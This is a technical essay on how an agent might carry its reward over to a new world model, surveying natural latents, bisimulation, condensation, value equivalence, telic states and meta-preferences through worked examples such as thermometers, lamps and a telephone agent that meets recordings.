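A latent with both properties is called natural. Suppose a room has two thermometers. If the room is warm, each reads 20 or 21 degrees with equal probability, and if it is cold, each reads 10 or 11 with equal probability, with independent errors. "Warm or cold" is then a natural latent, because we can determine it from either reading, and once we know it, one reading doesn't help us predict the other.

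The main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant latent. To prove this in the exact case, let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant latent, and fix a value of Λ. X1 and X2 are then independent, so f₁(X1) and f₂(X2) are too. But both equal Λ′, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Λ′ has only one value for each value of Λ.

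### The guarantee in both directions

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and that each agent's latent mediates between them. If Alice's latent is natural, it is then a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Bob's model also shows how to compute it:

value t of Bob's latent → predicted X1 → f₁(X1) = value of Alice's latent.

Bob's model may leave X1 uncertain, but every possible value of X1 gives the same result. For example, suppose the new model of the room describes the motion of molecules. If the thermometer would read either 20 or 21 in state t, and both count as warm, then t is a warm state. If the old reward depends only on whether the room is warm, the agent can give t the reward for "warm". This is a pullback of the old reward, and the agent finds the map from predictions alone.

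Conversely, only a natural latent has this guarantee. Bob could use either X1 or X2 as his latent, since each trivially mediates between X1 and X2. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which makes it redundant. The proof has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because a constant is also a function of every latent.

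An agent translating a goal needs only part of this. The old concept has to be redundant, and the new latent has to mediate.

### Coins and temperature

Real observables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error ε_red is the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one observable. The mediation error ε_med is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution and one in which X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

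In their worked example, a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. (Tracking the errors separately halves this bound, since the first batch determines its own median exactly.)

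Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The two batches have different medians in about 2% of cases overall, but far more often for these coins. The translation would therefore be unreliable for an agent that cares mainly about nearly fair coins, despite the small average error.

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature precisely from any region large enough to contain many molecules. Once we know the temperature, the detailed states of regions that are far apart are nearly independent. The theorem might help de Blanc's agent, which has to keep a region at a certain temperature, but the agent would need observables that both classical and quantum physics predict, such as thermometer readings. Wentworth and Lorell use the detailed states of the regions as their observables,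 and the agent describes those states differently in the two theories.

### Predicting the world

In a dynamics-only bisimulation, a model only has to predict its own next state, which an empty model does perfectly. Jenner compares this requirement with a stricter one, based on Wentworth's earlier work, in *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*:

| Requirement | What the current model state must predict | Does the empty model pass? |
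|---|---|---|
| Weak | The next model state | Yes |
| Strict | The next state of the world | No |

Any model that passes the strict test also passes the weak one, because we can predict the next state of the world and then summarise it. The strict test sets a minimum amount of information, so we can look for the smallest passing model without having to specify a utility function. Jenner instead proposes keeping the weak test and letting the agent's objective set the minimum, but an agent that can't yet express its objective in the new model can't do this.

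A natural latent for two observables, X1 and X2, satisfies two conditions. It mediates, which means that X1 and X2 are independent given the latent, and it is redundant, which means that either observable alone determines it. A latent can meet one condition without the other. For example, a constant is always redundant but mediates only if X1 and X2 are independent, and X1 itself always mediates but is redundant only if X2 determines it. A natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent, so any two natural latents for the same observables determine each other.

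For most systems, predicting the whole next state requires the whole current state. Jenner expects a short summary to pass the strict test only when the two states are far enough apart for noise to wipe out most of the detail. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a Markov chain that, over many steps, conserves one part of its state and loses information about the rest. The conserved part is an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. But an agent may also value the part that isn't conserved. In the umbrella example, the agent needs to know whether it is raining, even though the current weather gives almost no information about the weather 50 steps later and so isn't a natural latent over that interval.

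Jenner also shows how the choice of what to predict can determine a concept, even without a utility function. Suppose a computer can store only about ten digits of each number. If it only adds numbers, the 1,000th to 1,010th digits after the decimal point work almost as well as the leading digits. If it also multiplies, only the leading digits work, because every other digit of a product depends heavily on digits elsewhere in the two numbers. So the leading digits matter even if nobody has said what the numbers are for, although someone has still chosen the operations.

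### When the predictions change

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X1 and X2, though they may disagree about other observables. The proof uses this assumption only to ensure that f₁(X1) and f₂(X2) are equal in Bob's model as well as in Alice's. An agent that already has both models can check this equality directly.

In de Blanc's corridors, two sensor readings taken at the same square always agree in both models. The concept "at the right end" therefore carries over, as it did in de Blanc's own test.

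The squares in the middle need other observables. Let X1 be the number of moves to the left end and X2 the number to the right end. In the old corridor, the agent can calculate its square as X1 + 1 or as 4 − X2, so the square is a natural latent. In new square 3, both ends are two moves away, and the calculations give old square 3 and old square 2. The results differ everywhere in the new corridor:

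| New square | Old square by distance to the left end | Old square by distance to the right end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | None | 4 |

These are the same eight pairs that made up the smallest dynamics-only bisimulation. The old concept of a square combined the distance from the left and the distance from the right, which no longer coincide. The agent can learn from the check that its concept has split, but not which of the two distances its goal was about.

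Two agents whose predictions seem close can have very different latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post on the theory, describes a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty, and each meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

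The post offers a partial fix, using randomly redrawn copies of the observables as the latent. Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the observables, though they still disagree about which values are likely. One reader doubted that the original result was a flaw, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a system. That seems right about learning, but 50 bits of evidence would then be enough to give Alice a new model in which the message sent and the message received are unrelated, while her goal is still about "the message".

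### The choice of observables

Alice and Bob also have to divide what they observe into X1 and X2 in the same way. The two lamps from earlier show how much depends on this. Suppose each lamp is on or off with equal probability, independently of the other, and two light sensors watch each lamp. We can divide the four sensors between X1 and X2 in different ways:

| Sensors in X1 | Sensors in X2 | Natural latent |
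|---|---|---|
| One on each lamp | One on each lamp | The state of both lamps |
| One on A, both on B | One on A | The state of lamp A |
| Both on A, one on B | One on B | The state of lamp B |
| Both on A | Both on B | Nothing |

The predictions for the four sensors are the same in every row. The division alone selects one of the models that the dynamics leave open. If it selects lamp B, Bob's latent might record only lamp B, so an agent that wants lamp A on has no guarantee. No division helps with the diamond in the sealed box.

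### How often natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if X1 and X2 are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. Suppose two sensors on the same lamp are each wrong 1% of the time. Every combination of readings can then occur, so the only quantity that both readings determine is a constant. Knowing a constant leaves the readings correlated, so there is no exact natural latent, even though each reading leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the lamp.

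*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates the two conditions to older measures of common information. Wyner's measure is the least information a latent needs to mediate between the variables, and Gács and Körner's is the most information that both variables contain exactly. For typical distributions these amounts differ, so no latent meets both conditions. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) therefore calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects" and works with the error terms.

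A looser definition also lets a latent contain noise that the observables don't reveal. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) proves that whenever an approximate latent of this looser kind exists, so does one that the observables nearly determine. The stricter definition therefore excludes less than it might seem to. But neither definition covers a value that depends on something only one observable reveals.

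### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with many observables at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list. Each notebook is tagged with certain questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If each answer has its own notebook, the clerk fetches any shared material twice for a visitor who asks two questions. If everything is in one notebook, the clerk fetches too much for a single question. A better scheme puts what several answers share into a notebook tagged with exactly those questions. In the theory, the questions are observables, or "given variables", and the notebooks are latents. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the amount of text fetched equals the information in their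 answers taken together.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin toss sets the topic of three words to animals or tools, and each word is one of two from that topic. One word carries two bits of information, but two words carry only three, because they share the topic. A question about two of the words takes four bits if the words are stored separately, but only three if the topic is stored once, with one further bit for each word.

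Eisenstat proved that perfect condensations of the same variables must agree. For any set of tags, consider all the latents whose tags include that set. These latents in one perfect condensation and their counterparts in another determine each other. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which all the observables share a single latent.

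In the lamp example, condensation removes the need to divide the sensors into two groups. With the four sensors as four variables, the perfect condensation has one latent for lamp A and one for lamp B. But the result still depends on what the sensors measure. If we replace the two sensors on lamp B with two that show whether the lamps agree, the four readings together carry the same information as before, but the latents are now lamp A and whether the lamps agree.

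Demski also warns that a perfect condensation may not exist, even approximately. Suppose there are only three sensors: one for lamp A, one for lamp B and one for whether the lamps agree. Any two readings determine the third, but no two have any information in common. Storing the three readings separately takes three bits, when two would be enough to recover them all. Any arrangement that avoids this needs more bits than necessary to answer some question about fewer of the readings.

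Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for weaker conditions that would still make the latents nearly unique. If two condensations are almost perfect, and the latents within each affect clearly different sets of observables, the latents should match one to one. Without that separation, each latent in one model is approximately determined by a few latents in the other. For example, one model may explain a random walk by its position at a few moments, and another may use different moments. A goal about a position in the first model would then carry over only approximately, as a function of several latents in the second. Eisenstat leaves open how far this analysis extends.

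There is little experimental evidence so far. Kirchner scored features extracted from small language models, including GPT-2. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents each input with a few active features, achieved 86% of the best possible improvement. On random passages of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing the words separately. The experiment defined its variables by word position, and Kirchner thinks the passages may still share concepts that aren't tied to position. The experiments didn't test whether two good condensations find the same concepts, as an agent changing its model would need them to.

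*Condensation and relevance* (2026) points out that both theories begin with variables the two models already share. Demski suggests thinking of these variables as questions of interest to us, since dividing experience into observables involves a choice of concepts. On this view, the agent's values can influence which concepts it finds, through the questions it chooses. It could even add the question of how much reward a state earns, but it would need to know R1 to answer this in the new model.

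## Can any equivalence of behaviour find what matters without being told?

Every method for finding a correspondence has needed something besides the transition probabilities, such as a signal, a sensor reading or a way of dividing up the observables. The general reason is that an agent can state a goal on a merged model only if the merger keeps apart the states that the goal treats differently, and the same dynamics are compatible with many goals.

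### Each equivalence preserves its own set of rewards

We can define a reward on a quotient exactly when the reward is constant on every class of merged states. Different equivalences therefore let the agent express different sets of values. Suppose E merges states s and t, and E′ keeps them apart. The reward that is 1 on the E′ class containing s and 0 everywhere else is constant on the classes of E′ but not on those of E, because E merges s with t, which has reward 0.

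The transition condition can be put in the same terms. Let v be any function that is constant on the classes, and read v(s′) as the worth of the next state. The transition condition holds exactly when the expected worth

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

is also constant on the classes, for every such v and every action a. One direction is the step that showed bisimilar states to have equal value. For the other, if v is 1 on one class C and 0 elsewhere, the sum is P(C | s, a), so the condition follows. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a corresponding result for full bisimulation. There the update adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action, and a grouping is a bisimulation exactly when this update always turns functions that are constant on the groups into functions of the same kind.

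The dynamics therefore exclude some sets of rewards but usually leave several. In the example of two lamps with toggles, there are five groupings of the four states in which the current group and the action determine the next group. Sixteen rewards on these states use only the values 0 and 1. The grouping that puts all the states together preserves only the two constant rewards. Each of the three groupings with two groups preserves four, and the grouping that keeps every state separate preserves all sixteen. Eight of the sixteen, such as the reward for having both lamps on, are preserved only when every state is kept separate.

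### Only the identity preserves every reward

If an agent doesn't know which reward it will need and wants an equivalence that preserves every reward, its only option is the identity, which relates each state only to itself. Suppose an equivalence merges two different states, s and t. The reward that is 1 on s and 0 on every other state isn't constant on their class, so the equivalence doesn't preserve it.

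A few rewards can be enough to force an equivalence to keep every state apart. Ten lamps have 1,024 states, and any two states differ in at least one lamp, so an equivalence that preserves ten rewards, one for each lamp being on, has to distinguish all of them.

The "ugly duckling theorem", which Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969, shows that we can't choose which states to merge by counting the rewards that give them the same value. Consider all the rewards that use only 0 and 1. For any two different states, the four possible pairs of values are equally common, and the values agree in two of the four. Every pair of states therefore agrees on exactly half of the rewards, so no pair is more similar than any other. To merge states by similarity, we have to count some rewards more than others.

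*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a parallel result for whole models with the same states and actions. Grimm and colleagues choose a set of policies and a set of functions on the states. Two models are value equivalent if, for each chosen policy and function, they agree on the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the function at the next state.

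In the heated room, suppose the only chosen function is 1 when the room is warm and 0 when it is cold. A model that is wrong about the blind still passes, as long as it is right about the rewards and the temperature. If we add a function that is 1 when the blind is up, that model fails. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and that with all policies and functions only the true model is left. We don't need all of them to single out the true model, because models that agree on some functions also agree on their weighted sums. In the four-state room with known rewards, four independent functions are enough if the policies cover both actions.

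Grimm and colleagues see this dependence on a choice as an advantage, because an agent with limited capacity should devote it to the functions it will use. They show that the usual method, which fits the transitions as closely as possible regardless of how they will be used, can fail to find a model that is exactly right for the chosen functions. But this helps only an agent that knows roughly what it will use the model for.

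### A choice of family is a judgement about value

Each of the earlier proposals protects a family of rewards, broader than one known reward but narrower than all possible rewards. Bastankhah and colleagues protect rewards that depend only on features relevant to control. Kosoy's instrumental rewards depend only on what experiments can measure, and natural latents protect rewards that depend on information several observables share. Each family leaves out some goals, such as carrying an umbrella when it rains or owning a real diamond in a sealed box, so adopting one means accepting that the agent may lose the goals outside it.

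This is a judgement about value, but a much weaker one than a reward. If someone tells the agent that both the weather and the umbrella matter, the agent knows to keep all four states distinct, but not whether getting wet is good or bad. An agent can therefore be told more or less about what matters, and we can ask how much any proposal requires it to be told.

### A distinction the old model never drew

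Merging states can discard a distinction the agent already cared about. A new model can also introduce distinctions that the old reward never covered.

Suppose an agent values conversations with people. Its old model has two states, "alone" with reward 0 and "in conversation" with reward 1. Calling someone or staying on the line always leads to "in conversation", and hanging up always leads to "alone". The agent then learns that half of its calls reach a recording. It had never noticed because the recordings are so good, but a faint click on the line distinguishes them from people. Its new model has three states: alone, talking with a person, and talking with a recording. A call from "alone" leads to a person or a recording with equal probability, and staying on the line keeps the same partner.

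Here the dynamics allow only one map to the old model. Calling must always lead to "in conversation", so both kinds of call have to correspond to that state, and hanging up must always lead to "alone". The map preserves transitions exactly. Its pullback gives a reward of 1 both for talking with a person and for talking with a recording.

Any pullback R1 = R0∘f gives the same reward to all the new states that f sends to one old state. R0 is defined on only two states, and neither distinguishes people from recordings, so the equal reward doesn't mean the agent has concluded that recordings are as good as people. If the designers wrote "in conversation" with people in mind, a reward of 1 for people and 0 for recordings fits their intention better than the pullback does.

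The difference affects what the agent should do. Under the pullback, it may as well stay on the line with whoever answers. If only people count and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that starts alone can expect a total of 4.5 by following this plan, or about 7.6 by hanging up on recordings and calling again.

The agent may then lose the distinction between people and recordings. If it shrinks the new model using the pullback as the reward, people and recordings have equal rewards and equal chances of moving to each block, so the standard algorithm merges them and returns the old two-state model. If someone later asked the agent to avoid recordings, the model it plans with would have no separate state for them.

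A rule based only on the dynamics has to reward people and recordings equally, because swapping them leaves every transition probability unchanged, as with the symmetries of the ring. Treating the click as a label would break this symmetry and keep the two states apart, but it wouldn't determine their rewards or give the agent a reason to prefer calls without a click.

The agent also can't treat every new distinction as important. The new model of the heated room splits "warm" into two states by the position of the blind, and the pullback correctly ignores that split. In both this example and the one with the recording, a transition-preserving map sends two new states to one old state, so the agent can't tell from the form of the map that the recording might matter and the blind doesn't.

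A post on the Alignment Forum, *technical model refinement formalism*, calls a reward in a new world model a refactoring of the old reward if the two agree wherever a new situation corresponds to an old one. A refactoring can take any value in new situations that have no old counterpart. If there isn't exactly one natural refactoring, the change of model "splinters" the reward. In one of the post's examples, smiles and happiness no longer go together. By contrast, a reward for an object's momentum has a natural refactoring if momentum still makes sense in the new model.

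For the agent with the telephone, the reward for calling a recording then depends on whether the call corresponds to an old conversation. If it does, the reward must be 1, but if the call is a new kind of situation, the reward is open. The formalism doesn't settle which is true, because it takes the correspondence as given and doesn't specify what makes a refactoring natural. It does allow the agent to notice that two plausible refactorings disagree, even though the agent can't tell which is right.

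### Letting the objective set the detail

One reply is that the agent's objective, not the dynamics, should determine what matters. In *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, Jenner argues that the objective sets the least detail a useful model can have, and that the agent can then look for the smallest model that has at least this much detail and predicts its own next state. For exact groupings of states in a finite MDP, that model is the bisimulation quotient.

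In the new model that objective is R1, so the agent would already need the reward it is looking for. The agent could use the pullback instead, but the smallest adequate model would then merge people and recordings. It does better to treat Jenner's minimum as a lower bound and keep more detail than the pullback requires until it knows whether the detail matters, though this makes the model larger.

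The input could be weaker if many different objectives required the same model. Jenner suggests something close to this, that if good abstractions really are natural, then for many plausible objectives the smallest adequate model should also predict the world itself. The lamps give this idea some support, but the support is unhelpful because the model that most arbitrary goals require is the full one, which merges nothing. Among all rewards that use only 0 and 1, the share that requires the full model is half for two lamps, 72% for three and 95% for four.

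But actual goals aren't arbitrary. Jenner, discussing why computers store the leading digits of a number, links people's concern with those digits to their having evolved values defined in terms of abstractions that work well. If this is right, the distinctions people care about will often help with prediction, which would be useful evidence about where to look for a human goal in a new model. It wouldn't decide the case of the recordings, since telling recordings from people hardly helps the agent predict its calls.

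### States made from goals

A more radical reply denies that an agent should start with states and then add values. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, start with experiences, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. A goal is a preference ranking over probability distributions on these sequences. Two distributions belong to the same "telic" state (from the Greek *telos*, an end) if the agent ranks them equally. In symbols, if Δ(H) is the set of distributions and ∼ is indifference under the goal g, the states are the classes

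S_g = Δ(H) / ∼.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) illustrates this with six routes to a park. If you only want to reach the park, all six form one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, they split into the routes that pass your favourite café and those that don't. The idea draws on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose, as when we call various objects cups because we can drink from them. On this account, an agent constructs its states from its goal rather than discovering them.

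If this is the right way to think about states, no equivalence of behaviour can find what matters without being told, because the equivalence is defined by the goal. The approach does help an agent in an ontological crisis, because a ranking of experiences, like Kosoy's instrumental rewards, can still apply after the agent's model changes. But the ranking has to cover every distribution over experiences. Maximising expected total reward is only one special case of such a goal, so the approach needs a richer input than the reward the agent lacks. If the agent observes the click, the ranking must already determine whether calls with a click are worse, though the designers had never thought about recordings.

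Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of where states come from still leaves them to explain where observations and actions come from. They suggest that goals may shape these as well, over a lifetime or through evolution. They also note that telic states discard information irrelevant to the goal, so the current state may not be enough to predict the next one.

They applied the theory to rats that chose between two wells of sugar water that differed in amount or delay. For each rat, they estimated the weights on large amounts, short delays and the right-hand side that best fitted its choices. The weights on amount and delay were larger than those for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight on side was not. This estimates a goal from behaviour, but the researchers had picked the three features in advance. The experiment therefore estimated a reward within a family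 they supplied, and didn't test whether the rats' own states came from their goals.

The theory also allows goals to change. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) describes an algorithm that revises a goal. In the paper's example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to end up in a region to the right, not one to the left. When the right-hand region moves further away, the agent can no longer reach the desired telic state by a small enough change of policy. The algorithm adds an intermediate state that the agent can reach, and ranks it between the agent's present state and the desired one.

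Here goals and states change together, and because the process begins with a goal, it isn't circular. But the revision happens because the agent couldn't reach what it wanted, not because its goal had become unclear. The algorithm might help an agent that seldom gets through to a person, but it can't determine what a recording is worth.

### Values in the way we divide possibilities

The philosopher Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that for human beings neither states nor values come first. In her main example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She now rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, but she still plans her week around the Sabbath, counts days from sunset, and asks herself at lunch whether to have meat or dairy. The question affects what she eats, since asking "spicy or not?" might have led to another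 meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life, because those values survive in how she divides up her options.

The obvious objection is that these divisions only reflect values and aren't part of them. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. Suppose a designer builds three robots for a set of hedge mazes, one to trim the hedges, one to find the way out and one to clear the paths. The designer can score each possible state space by the expected utility of the best plan it allows, minus a penalty for the computation it requires. The trimmer needs the height and length of the hedges, the navigator needs a floor plan, and the third robot needs the position and weight of the obstacles. Someone who saw only the three state spaces could guess which belonged to which robot. But the reward came first, and the reward, the environment and the computation penalty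 together determine everything about the state spaces that isn't arbitrary.

Aronowitz argues that this derivation fails for people in two ways. Their state spaces contain information about values that one couldn't derive from what they currently find rewarding. This information also has intelligible causes of its own, such as physical surroundings, culture and personal history. In an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018), people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers marked a change of direction as a new event more often than German speakers, which matches how the two languages describe motion. Keeping old divisions of the state space can also be efficient, because a person who redrew them after every change of values would have to translate past knowledge each time.

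There is fairly good evidence that people don't derive their divisions from their current rewards. The evidence that the divisions are themselves values is weaker, because someone can press a key when a walker turns a corner without caring about corners. Aronowitz also knows of no experiment on cases like Masha's, where past values shape present divisions. The argument therefore depends on how best to describe such people. In another example, Hamza wants to help birds but compares windows by the number of panes, although he knows that the coating matters more. We could say that he values birds fully but plans badly. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he consistently compared windows this way, and allows him to resolve the conflict either by redrawing his options or by caring less about birds.

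For an agent that changes its model, the maze designer's method is circular, because scoring a state space requires a reward on the detailed new states, which is what the agent is trying to find. But the idea of latent values suggests that the old state space may contain information about the designers' concerns that R0 lacks. If the old model separated conversations with friends from conversations with strangers, even though both earned a reward of 1 and nothing in the dynamics required the distinction, the designers may have cared about the difference. The agent would then have a reason to keep that distinction in the new model.

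The inference is much weaker when the old model lacks a distinction. We can infer values from a state space only relative to what its maker knew about the environment. The designers of the agent with the telephone didn't know about recordings, so the lack of a state for recordings is no evidence that the designers wouldn't have cared about the distinction. An old state space is therefore a weaker input than R1, and the agent already has it, but it contains little information about distinctions that nobody had considered.

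### Preferences about what a reward should look like

Colthurst's commentary on de Blanc proposes that the designers supply the missing judgement in advance, by giving the agent "meta-preferences", a prior probability distribution over all reward functions. When the model changes, the agent would consider only the new reward functions whose average over the new states corresponding to each old state equals that state's old reward, and would choose the most probable of them.

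Unlike the pullback, this lets refinements of one old state differ in value. Take Colthurst's robot, which learned that each position on its line was really ten. If y is the number of the new position, the reward (y − 4.5)/10 rises evenly and has the right average over every group of ten. It reaches 9.45 at the far end, which is more than any old position was worth. (Colthurst's own suggestion, y/10, has averages that are too high by 0.45.)

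Colthurst names three considerations that might go into the prior:

- Smoothness means that states have similar rewards if the agent's actions easily lead from one to the other.
- Symmetry means that the reward stays the same under rearrangements that respect the effects of the actions.
- Simplicity means that a short and fast program can compute the reward.

These are much weaker inputs than R1. The designers could write them down before anyone knew what the new model would be, and they seem to give the robot on the line what it wanted. But all three meta-preferences would lead an agent to treat recordings as people. The average reward for people and recordings has to be 1, so the candidates include 1 for each, and 2 for people with 0 for recordings. Giving both a reward of 1 is smoother and simpler, and it is the only choice that respects the symmetry between them.

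A prior that favoured people would need some notion of a person and the judgement that people matter more than good imitations. Colthurst doesn't claim that the mathematical considerations are enough. Suppose designers make a robot risk-averse about one resource, and it later discovers another. Only its meta-preferences, or what it learns about exchanging the two, could make it cautious about the new one. Colthurst thinks there is no right answer, fixed in advance, about whether it should be. Designers have to provide good meta-preferences. Colthurst adds that evolution failed to do this for us, since it gave us a taste for sugar and a fear of spiders but no adequate way to translate them into values for quantum wave functions.

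### Vicious circles and revision

None of these replies shows that an equivalence can find what matters from behaviour alone, but they do suggest that values and states can depend on each other without a vicious circle. Amir and colleagues argue that traditional accounts, in which agents choose their goals by value, contain such a circle, because an agent that picked all its goals this way would need a standard of value before it had any goals. Similarly, an agent that derives R1 from a correspondence and the correspondence from R1 has nothing to start from. In the corridor, this procedure confirmed four different guesses.

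A process of revision starts from values the agent already has, and takes in new information as it goes. Suppose the designers tell the agent with the telephone that "in conversation" meant talking with a person. It then knows that being alone is worth 0 and talking with a person is worth 1, and only the worth of a recording, r, is open. If it stays on the line with a recording, it can expect a total of 10r. If it always hangs up on recordings and calls again, it can expect, from the moment it hears the click,

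(r + 4.05) / 0.595.

The two are equal when r is about 0.82. The agent therefore needs to know only whether r is higher than that, meaning whether a recording is worth more than about four-fifths as much as a person. This is far less information than a full reward function, but R0 and the dynamics don't provide it.

Revision also needs a rule for whether to change the goal or the model when the two conflict. If Hamza comes to care less about birds because he never thinks about them when he plans, we might accept that he has changed his mind. But if an agent dropped part of its goal because that part was awkward to express in its new model, its designers would consider this the failure they had wanted to prevent.

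Finally, the agent has to know what to ask. It must keep distinguishing people from recordings until it has an answer, so it can't begin by shrinking the new model with the pullback. But the new model may also distinguish calls by the pitch of the voice, the hour and the make of the telephone, and each of these distinctions matters under some reward. An agent that asked about all of them would be back at the identity relation, which merges nothing. It can skip distinctions that wouldn't change its plan under any plausible reward, but someone has to tell it which rewards are plausible.
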